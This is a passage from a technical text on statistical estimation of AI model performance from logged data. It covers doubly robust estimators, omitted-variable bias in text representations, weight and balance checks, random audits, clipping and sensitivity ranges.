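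Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, rejected the suggestion that they had picked a convenient example. They had fixed its main features in advance to match the dieting study, and had expected the doubly robust methods to outperform the alternatives. When those methods did worse, Kang and Schafer considered looking for another example but decided that would be cherry-picking.

They attributed the result to the pattern of the regression's errors. The regression predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends. These errors cancelled exactly among the people with observed outcomes and almost exactly among the others, whose outcomes averaged only 1.68 points above the predictions. Since half the outcomes were missing, the estimated mean was too low by 0.84. The errors followed a similar pattern in both groups, which made them hard for a propensity model to correct.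 In the reversed simulation, the regression predicted too high across the whole range for the people whose outcomes were now missing. The observed errors varied with the propensity, so the problem was visible in the data. Adding four terms based on the propensity to the regression reduced its error from 5.16 to 2.77.

Others found further cases where regression fails. Kang and Schafer describe one by Zhiqiang Tan, who changed a single input so that the regression explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the observed outcomes but was badly biased for the missing ones. A close fit to observed cases therefore doesn't show that a model will work where outcomes are missing. Tsiatis and Davidian argued more generally that it is as easy to build a simulation in which extrapolation ruins the regression as one in which the regression succeeds.

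The dispute therefore didn't produce a general ranking of the methods. Kang and Schafer mention an earlier clinical trial analysis in which a doubly robust method did slightly better than one based on outcome models alone. The smallest fitted propensities there were 0.07 and 0.14, and the outcome models explained about half of the variance. Those conditions are much milder than the ones that produced a weight of 17,068, and are similar to those of a router that tries every model fairly often. Logs of whole responses are usually closer to the extreme case.

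### Why both models tend to fail together

Having two chances to be nearly right helps more if the models fail for separate reasons. If each model had a 60 per cent chance of being good enough and their failures were independent, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one was good enough. If a shared cause made them always fail together, that chance would be only 60 per cent.

In AI evaluation, both models are often wrong for the same reason. An evaluator working with text usually converts each prompt to an embedding and uses it as input to both models. Suppose the router had access to whether a request was easy or hard, but the embedding encodes this correctly only some of the time. Suppose also that the evaluator fits both models as well as the embedding allows.

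| Difficulty identified correctly | Estimate from all three methods | Share of the bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.580 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.612 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.644 | 53% |
| 95% | 0.668 | 73% |
| 99% | 0.693 | 94% |

An embedding that is right 80 per cent of the time removes only about a quarter of the bias. The router sent B four times as large a share of the hard requests as of the easy ones, so half of the requests that look easy and went to B are hard. The outcome model therefore learns a success rate of 0.70 for requests that look easy, when B's true rate on all such requests is 0.82. The model's errors sum to zero within each apparent level of difficulty, so the correction term is zero and does not reveal the bias.

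A variable that nobody recorded, such as the difficulty of a developer's codebase, has the same effect, and here a better embedding wouldn't help.

Both models can also be weak in the same region of the data. Suppose 5 per cent of requests are in Welsh and the router never sends them to B. The true propensity is zero, so the relative weighting error is 1 whatever the evaluator estimates, and weighting corrects none of the outcome model's error. If the outcome model predicts a success rate of 0.8 for these requests and the truth is 0.3, the estimated success rate across all requests is 0.025 too high. If the router had sent B a few Welsh requests, both models would have to learn from those few.

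Shared training data can cause a similar failure even when the log is large. An evaluator may build the outcome model and the propensity classifier from the same pretrained language model. If that model was trained on little Welsh text, it may represent Welsh requests poorly for both tasks. In the earlier example of an answer with one wrong digit, the predictor and the embedding may both fail to reflect the error.

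Recorded propensities avoid this problem, because a poor embedding can then spoil the outcome model but not the weights.

### Information missing from text representations

Lin and colleagues formalize this problem in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They consider an evaluator who has labelled texts from a source distribution and unlabelled texts from a target distribution, and wants to estimate a language model's performance on the target. The outcome model and the weights both depend on a numerical representation of the text. This representation can omit information that was never in the text, such as facts about the person who wrote or labelled it, as well as information that is obvious to a human reader but lost when the text is converted to numbers.

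They adapt an earlier result to bound the bias:

$$|\text{bias}|\le\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

From the data, the evaluator can estimate $\sigma$, the typical size of the outcome model's errors, and $\nu$, the root mean square of the weights. The other three quantities depend on the omitted variables. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the outcome model's remaining squared error that these variables would explain. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight. $\rho$ is the size of the correlation between the changes they would make to the predictions and to the weights. An omitted variable causes no bias if it affects only the outcome or only the weights.

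We can calculate all five quantities for the router log that never recorded difficulty. The labelled cases are the requests that went to B, and the target is all requests. The prediction of 0.58 has a typical error of $\sigma=0.494$, and the weights are all equal, so $\nu=1$. Adding difficulty to the models would explain 10.5 per cent of the squared error, which gives $C_Y=0.324$, and would raise the average squared weight by 56 per cent, which gives $C_D=0.75$. It would also raise the prediction and the weight for easy requests and lower them for hard ones. These changes are exactly proportional, so $\rho=1$. The bound is 0.12, which equals the bias of the estimate. An evaluator with only this log would know $\sigma$ and $\nu$, but would have to judge how large the other three could plausibly be.

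Lin and colleagues tested doubly robust evaluation on GPT-4.1's math performance. The source was MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen during training. The targets were two altered versions from the MATH-Perturb benchmark, one with superficial changes such as different numbers and one with changes to the underlying logic. They had the correct answers for both targets, so they could compare the doubly robust estimates with GPT-4.1's true performance. The estimates were too high for both targets, and more so for the problems with changed logic.

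They repeated the analysis with several text representations, from simple word lists to GPT-4.1's own. For the problems with changed logic, most of the simpler representations gave nearly equal weights, as if the source and target were almost the same. This happened because those representations couldn't distinguish problems that need different reasoning, but an evaluator could mistake it for good overlap. GPT-4.1's representation did show a difference, and omitted variables appeared to affect it least.

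Memorisation may explain part of the optimism. If GPT-4.1 solved some MATH problems because it had seen them in training, those successes are weak evidence of how well it would solve altered problems, however similar the wording. Reweighting can't fix this. If every source problem was in the training data and no altered problem was, the source contains no unseen problems to give more weight to. The bound wouldn't strictly apply either, because it assumes overlap on the omitted variables as well as the recorded ones.

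The strength of omitted variables also seems to vary widely between tasks. Lin and colleagues trained models to allow for different amounts of omitted information and checked which setting worked best on new data. The best value of $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ was about 0.8 for rating how positive a sentence feels, where the source and target differed in the feeling the writer intended, and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different social media site. This evidence is indirect, since the setting that works best in training need not equal the true strength, but a difference of more than tenfold suggests that no single allowance would suit every evaluation.

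### What the optimality results guarantee

*The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023) shows that, without further knowledge, no formula for combining two imperfect models can improve much on the standard kind of correction in the worst case.

They prove this for the *expected conditional covariance*, which measures how strongly an action and an outcome vary together among cases with the same context. It is closely related to the effect of an action, and the usual estimator is

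$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i-\hat\pi(x_i)\bigr)\bigl(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the action was taken and 0 otherwise, $\hat\pi$ is its predicted probability, and $\hat\mu$ is the predicted outcome from the context alone. Like that of a doubly robust estimate of a mean, its bias is an average product of the two models' errors.

The two models are black boxes, fitted to other data by any method. The only assumption about their accuracy is that their mean squared errors are at most $r$ for the outcome and $s$ for the propensity. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that for every possible estimator, some truth within these limits produces a mean squared error of at least a constant times

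$$r\,s+\frac{1}{n}$$

The proof constructs two sets of possible truths that are equally compatible with the black boxes and very hard to tell apart using the data, but imply different answers. The usual estimator's error is at most another constant times the same expression, so the estimator is optimal up to a constant factor.

Suppose both models have a typical error of 0.1, so $r$ and $s$ are both 0.01. Ignoring constants, the product of the models' errors contributes about 0.01 to the estimate's error, as much as the sampling error from 10,000 cases. Collecting far more cases would then help only if they also improved the models. Multiplying the two models' predictions without the correction would guarantee only an error within about 0.14.

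*Higher-order estimators* can do better when the true functions are known to be smooth enough. They estimate the remaining product bias and subtract it, which is possible because smoothness makes similar contexts informative about one another. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that these methods depend on the details of the smoothness assumption. An evaluator who uses a large neural network usually can't say what assumption its accuracy depends on, so with black-box models alone, there is no guarantee that subtracting the estimated bias reduces the error.

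The theorem is consistent with Kang and Schafer's result because it concerns the worst case compatible with the models' accuracy. Regression can do better on a particular dataset if its errors happen to cancel. The theorem also ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal when choosing between two estimators on one log. Its estimator for the expected conditional covariance also never divides by a propensity, so it can't produce a weight of 17,068. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect similar limits for other causal quantities, but extreme weights would still need separate treatment.

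An optimal estimate can still be inaccurate. If both models keep errors of a fixed size, the worst-case error remains too, and the theorem rules out only a better guaranteed rate from the same information. The quantities $r$ and $s$ measure how far the models are from the truth *given the recorded context*. In the router log without a record of difficulty, both could be zero, and the estimate would still be 0.58.

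## Checking an estimate and limiting the damage

An evaluator can use the log to detect some wrong models, but not all. Five checks are worth running in order. The first three use only contexts, actions and weights, so the evaluator can finish them before looking at any outcome. This matters because someone who has already seen the estimates may keep adjusting the models until the result looks right.

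### Checks on the weights

The simplest check is the average weight. If the propensities are correct, the weights average one over the whole log, apart from chance variation. In the router example, this average includes the zero weights of requests that went to A. The evaluator has to check the average before normalising the weights, because normalised weights always average one.

The next check is balance, which means that the weighted share of each recorded feature among the cases with outcomes should match its share in the whole log. Half of the router's requests are easy, so easy requests should carry half of the weight. The effective sample size then measures how unequal the weights are.

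The table shows the results of these checks for the true propensities and the five wrong sets from the previous section, based on the same log of 1,000 requests.

| Propensities (easy, hard) | Average weight | Weight on easy requests | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 (true) | 1.00 | 50% | 320 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 20% | 500 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.93 | 43% | 377 |
| 0.3, 0.6 | 1.00 | 33% | 450 |
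| 0.05, 0.8 | 2.50 | 80% | 154 |
| 0.3, 0.5 | 1.13 | 29% | 474 |

Two of the wrong sets have an average weight of exactly one because their propensities are too high for easy requests and too low for hard ones, so the errors cancel. The average does reveal the problem with the propensity of 0.05. An average of 0.93 is ambiguous, since chance alone typically moves it by about 0.04 in a log of this size.

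Checking balance reveals all five errors, but only because the log records difficulty. Even when the averages of recorded features match, their combinations can differ. Suppose half of the requests are long, half are about code, and the two are unrelated. A weighted sample could match both shares even if every long request in it was about code and no short one was. For free text, it helps to check features that the propensity model didn't use directly, such as the prompt's topic or language.

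Effective sample size can reveal that an estimate is imprecise, but a high value is no evidence that the weights are right. Four of the five wrong sets of propensities give a higher effective sample size than the true propensities, because they give too little extra weight to easy requests.

The effective sample size also leaves out cases without an outcome. In a typical sample from Kang and Schafer's simulation, with the wrong propensity model, Robins and colleagues found that the largest weight among people with observed outcomes was 80, while the largest value of one divided by the propensity among people with missing outcomes was 1,800. An evaluator can calculate this value for every case, and a large gap between the two groups means the log has almost no outcomes for some kinds of case.

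### Checks on the predictions and the estimates

The fourth check averages prediction errors within subgroups, with each prediction made by a model fitted to other cases. In the router log, the errors of the constant prediction cancel overall, but B's success rate on easy requests is 0.32 above the prediction. That gap has a standard error of 0.03, so chance can't explain it. Grouping cases by estimated propensity is also useful, because errors that vary with the propensity are likely to differ between cases with and without outcomes.

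Small errors in every subgroup show only that the model fits the cases where outcomes were observed. When the embedding identified difficulty correctly 80 per cent of the time, the errors were zero within each apparent level of difficulty, yet most of the bias remained. An evaluator who checks 40 subgroups should expect about two to show significant errors at the 5 per cent level by chance.

The last check compares the direct, IPW and doubly robust estimates. Since all three use the same log, the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between each pair of estimates, calculated from the case-by-case differences.

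- The doubly robust estimate minus the direct one is the correction term. It averages zero if the outcome model is correct, whatever the weights. With the constant prediction and the true propensities, it is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.025, so the outcome model must be wrong.
- The doubly robust estimate minus the IPW one is the plain average of the predictions minus their weighted average. It averages zero if the propensities are correct, whatever the predictions, so it is a balance check on the predicted outcome.

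Agreement between the estimates doesn't prove that either model is right, since all three also agree, at 0.58, when both models omit difficulty. Each comparison can reveal an error only if one model contains information the other lacks.

Robins and colleagues suggest fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then comparing the doubly robust estimates from every pair. The following grid shows the estimates from the router log with two models of each type.

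| | Constant prediction | Prediction by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant propensity | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Propensity by difficulty | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If a propensity model is correct, every estimate in its row approaches the truth. The constant propensity fails this test because its row contains both 0.58 and 0.70, and the constant prediction fails the same test on its column. But if nobody had recorded difficulty, every estimate in a much larger grid could be 0.58. Robins and colleagues also warn that the test may have little power to reject a wrong model. For example, two outcome models that make nearly the same predictions will usually give similar estimates even if the weights are wrong. They still see the grid as an informal way to check how much the answer depends on the choice of models.

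### Random audits

None of these checks can rule out an error that both models share, so the evaluator needs new data to do that. In a *random audit*, the evaluator draws a random sample of the target policy's outputs and obtains a trusted label for each. The evaluator sets the labelling probability, so the propensity model is correct by design. For the router, the operator could pick 500 requests at random, run B on all of them and label the results. The estimate would then not depend on how the router had assigned past requests or whether anyone had recorded their difficulty.

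The number of labels depends on the size of the error that the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects when the measured average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true average has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The standard error is $0.4/\sqrt n$, so

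$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times0.4}{0.05}\right)^2\approx502$$

Detecting an error of 0.02 would take about 3,100 labels. With only 100 labels, the audit would detect an error of 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

An audit that finds no significant error doesn't show that the error is zero. If 500 labels give an average difference of 0.01, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.025 to +0.045. The evaluator should therefore add the measured difference to the estimate even if it isn't significant, as prediction-powered inference does. *Causal Judge Evaluation* instead uses its residual audit as a pass-or-fail test. With 502 labels, an evaluator who corrected the estimate only after a failed test would leave an error of 0.05 uncorrected one time in five.

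Five hundred labels are enough for one average, but to detect an error of 0.05 in each of five languages, the evaluator would need about 500 labels per language. Rare failures are even harder to find. If a model gives dangerous advice on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 500 outputs has a 61 per cent chance of including no example of it.

The audit also depends on getting nearly all of the labels. If reviewers skip 60 of the 500 outputs because those outputs are long or unpleasant, the evaluator no longer knows the probability that an output gets labeled. The 60 outputs could all be passes or all be failures, so the pass rate has a range 12 percentage points wide before any sampling error.

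### Bounded estimators

Even without an audit, an evaluator can limit how badly an estimate can go wrong. At a minimum, an estimator should never give an impossible answer. Robins and colleagues describe a sample of 1,000 in which one person had an estimated weight of 17,068. If the outcome had been binary and that person had succeeded, the IPW estimate of the success rate would have been above 17, although a rate cannot exceed 1.

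They show that no exactly unbiased estimator of a success rate can guarantee an answer between 0 and 1, even if the propensities are known. They argue that keeping estimates within that range ("boundedness") matters more than unbiasedness when weights vary greatly, because nobody would publish an impossible success rate just because the estimator would be right on average over hypothetical repetitions of the study.

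One way to bound a doubly robust estimator is to adjust the outcome model until the correction term is zero, as targeted maximum likelihood and a regression weighted by inverse propensity do. For a success rate, the model's predictions must stay between 0 and 1, as they do in a logistic regression.

The other way is to adjust the propensities until the weighted average of the predictions equals their plain average, as Li and colleagues' stabilised method for recommenders also does. The doubly robust estimate then equals normalised IPW, so it can't leave the range of the observed outcomes. In the router pair with an estimated easy propensity of 0.05, the evaluator predicts 0.80 for easy requests and 0.40 for hard ones. The plain average prediction is 0.60, but the weighted average is 0.72 because easy requests carry 80 per cent of the weight. The averages match only if easy requests carry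 half the weight, which lowers the estimate from 0.85 to the true value of 0.70. The adjustment recovers the true value exactly only because the example has just two kinds of request. With many kinds, different sets of weights can balance the predictions and give different estimates.

In Kang and Schafer's simulation with both models wrong and 1,000 people, adjusting the propensities in this way reduced the root mean squared error from 83.9 to 3.8. Dividing the correction term by the sum of the weights instead reduced it to 13.9. In the reversed simulation, which had no such extreme errors, the adjustment made almost no difference (3.3 against 3.4).

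The form of the adjustment matters when the outcome has no natural limits. One version adds the inverse propensity to a linear regression as an extra input. If that input reaches 80 among the observed cases but 1,800 among the missing ones, the regression extrapolates far beyond its data. Robins and colleagues attribute this version's very poor results in Kang and Schafer's tests to such extrapolation.

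### Adaptive correction clipping

Limits of 0 and 1 can't catch an estimate of 0.85 when the truth is 0.70. Testa and colleagues propose tighter ones. In their method, *adaptive correction clipping*, the doubly robust estimate can't lie beyond the two simple estimates by more than a chosen *slack* $\delta$. If $L$ is the lower of the direct and IPW estimates and $U$ the higher, the method amounts to

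$$\hat V_{\text{clip}}=\min\bigl\{\max\{\hat V_{\text{DR}},\,L-\delta\},\;U+\delta\bigr\}$$

For any log and any pair of models, it follows that

$$\bigl|\hat V_{\text{clip}}-V\bigr|\le\max\bigl\{|\hat V_{\text{direct}}-V|,\;|\hat V_{\text{IPW}}-V|\bigr\}+\delta$$

where $V$ is the true value. The estimate also remains doubly robust. If one model is correct, the doubly robust estimate and that model's simple estimate approach the same value, so clipping does no lasting harm.

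The guarantee compares the clipped estimate only with the *worse* of the two simple estimates, so clipping may not improve the doubly robust estimate. The five router pairs illustrate this, with a true value of 0.70 and zero slack.

| Pair of models | Direct method | IPW | Doubly robust | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore difficulty | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Both slightly off | 0.65 | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.65 |
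| Errors cancel | 0.60 | 0.633 | 0.70 | 0.633 |
| One propensity far too low | 0.60 | 2.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Simple estimates right by luck | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.607 | 0.70 |

Clipping corrects the last estimate but makes two good ones worse. It doesn't change the estimate of 0.85, because an absurd IPW estimate makes the upper limit far too high. Normalised IPW would lower that limit to 0.82.

Testa and colleagues tested the method on Kang and Schafer's simulation. The table gives their results for 1,000 people with both models wrong.

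| Estimator | Root mean squared error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (direct method) | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| Doubly robust, clipped with no slack | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| IPW, with limits on extreme propensities | 1.91 | 1.33 |
| Doubly robust, clipped with slack | 2.16 | 1.66 |
| Regression weighted by inverse propensity | 3.29 | 2.95 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 5.30 | 4.38 |
| IPW, normalised | 11.10 | 2.56 |
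| Doubly robust, standard formula | 77.57 | 5.30 |

Clipping removes the extreme errors, but regression alone is still slightly more accurate. The standard doubly robust formula tends to give much too low an estimate in this simulation, and the regression estimate is usually the lower limit, so clipping often returns a value close to it. That works well because regression happens to be accurate here. In the reversed simulation, the average estimates that Robins and colleagues report are too high by 5.0 for regression, 3.7 for normalised IPW and 3.1 for the standard doubly robust formula. Clipping with no slack would typically have raised the doubly robust estimate, the most accurate of the three, towards the other two.

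With slack, the clipped estimator's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true mean 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for the standard formula. Both sets of intervals had an average width of 43.5 points, so clipping moved their centres closer to the truth without making them more informative. For clipping with no slack, Testa and colleagues simulate the estimator's distribution instead. Those intervals averaged only 5.4 points wide but contained the true mean 86 per cent of the time. The theory behind both kinds of interval assumes that the two models approach the truth, so it doesn't guarantee coverage when both are wrong.

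### How much slack to allow

Too little slack can spoil a good doubly robust estimate, and too much leaves a bad one alone. As a default, Testa and colleagues recommend

$$\delta=\sigma_Y\,\frac{\log n}{n^{1/4}}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For a pass rate near 0.7, $\sigma_Y$ is about 0.46, so a log of 10,000 cases gives a slack of 0.42. If both simple estimates were 0.70, the method would accept any doubly robust estimate between 0.28 and 1.12. The slack also shrinks very slowly, and would fall to 0.05 only with about 1.4 billion cases. For ordinary AI evaluations, the default is too loose to provide any protection.

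The simulation can't have used this default either. Its outcome has a standard deviation of about 36, so the slack for 1,000 people would be 44.5 points. Limits that loose could not have reduced the median error from 5.3 to 1.7. Testa and colleagues don't state the value they used. Adding slack to the zero-slack version changed the average estimate by 0.69, and slack can't move an estimate by more than its own size, so the slack must have been at least 0.69. Leaving $\sigma_Y$ out of the formula gives 1.23, which would fit the results, but this is only a guess.

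The theory restricts only how quickly the slack may shrink as the log grows, not how large it should be for a given log, so a hundredth of the default would meet the same condition. An evaluator who uses the method should therefore fix the slack before seeing the estimates and report the unclipped estimate as well.

Clipping can also change a study's conclusions. In the Alzheimer's data, it raised the number of peptides with a significant difference from 55 to 67. Testa and colleagues note that earlier research had linked the genes behind the 13 new findings to the disease. This is weak support because they did not correct for multiple tests, and testing 270 peptides at the 5 per cent level would produce about 13 significant results by chance if the disease affected none of them.

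### Allowing for a hidden confounder

Bounding and clipping don't help if the log lacks a variable that affected both selection and the outcome. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how far such a variable could move the estimate. Lin and colleagues use the bound $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$, which converts an assumption about the variable's strength into a range.

Suppose the estimated pass rate is 0.75, the outcome model's errors have a typical size of $\sigma=0.4$, and the average squared weight is $\nu^2=2$. The evaluator considers a hidden variable that would explain 10 per cent of the remaining squared error and raise the average squared weight by 10 per cent, from 2 to 2.2. In the worst case, its effects on predictions and weights are perfectly correlated, so $\rho=1$. The bias is then at most

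$$1\times\sqrt{0.1}\times\sqrt{0.1}\times0.4\times\sqrt2\approx0.057$$

and the pass rate could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.81. Sampling error comes on top of this. If the standard error is 0.02, adding the usual margin at both ends widens the range to about 0.65 to 0.85.

Suppose the operator will deploy the model only if its pass rate is above 0.70. The evaluator can also run the calculation in reverse to find how strong a hidden variable would have to be to account for the whole margin of 0.05. With equal effects on both sides, the required strength is about 9 per cent. The operator then has to judge whether a variable that strong is plausible.

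Recorded variables can help with that judgement. The evaluator removes one from both models, refits them, and measures how much it had contributed. In the router log, a hidden variable as strong as difficulty could shift the pass rate of 0.75 by up to 0.14. This comparison is only a guide, because a hidden variable could be stronger than all the recorded ones.

The bound covers only the bias from missing variables. It assumes that both models make the best use of the recorded context, so errors from a badly fitted model are additional.

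### When to report a value, a range or nothing

Reporting a single value with a confidence interval is reasonable, even with a poor outcome model, when the propensities are known by design and the effective sample size is large enough for the normal approximation. Propensities are known by design in a random audit, for example, or in a router log with recorded probabilities.

If the evaluator had to estimate the propensities, reporting a range is usually more honest than reporting a single estimate. The range should cover the estimates from every pair of models that passed the checks, and allow for a hidden variable of stated strength. For logs with highly variable weights, Robins and colleagues think a single estimate is never adequate. They recommend that the analyst either vary both models and the estimator, or not estimate the mean at all.

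A range can also deal with a small gap in overlap. In the earlier example, the router never sent B the Welsh requests, which were 5 per cent of the total. Suppose B's estimated success rate on all other requests is 0.74. Its success rate on Welsh requests must be between 0 and 1, so its overall rate is between 0.70 and 0.75, apart from sampling error. This range requires no assumption about how well B handles Welsh. Alternatively, the evaluator can report 0.74 and state that it applies only to requests in other languages.

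If the gap covers most of what the target policy would do, the same calculation gives a range too wide to use. This often happens when the log contains 1,000-token responses from a different language model, because a handful of responses carry nearly all the weight. The evaluator should then report how many of the new model's own outputs would need labels to estimate its value, rather than report a value.
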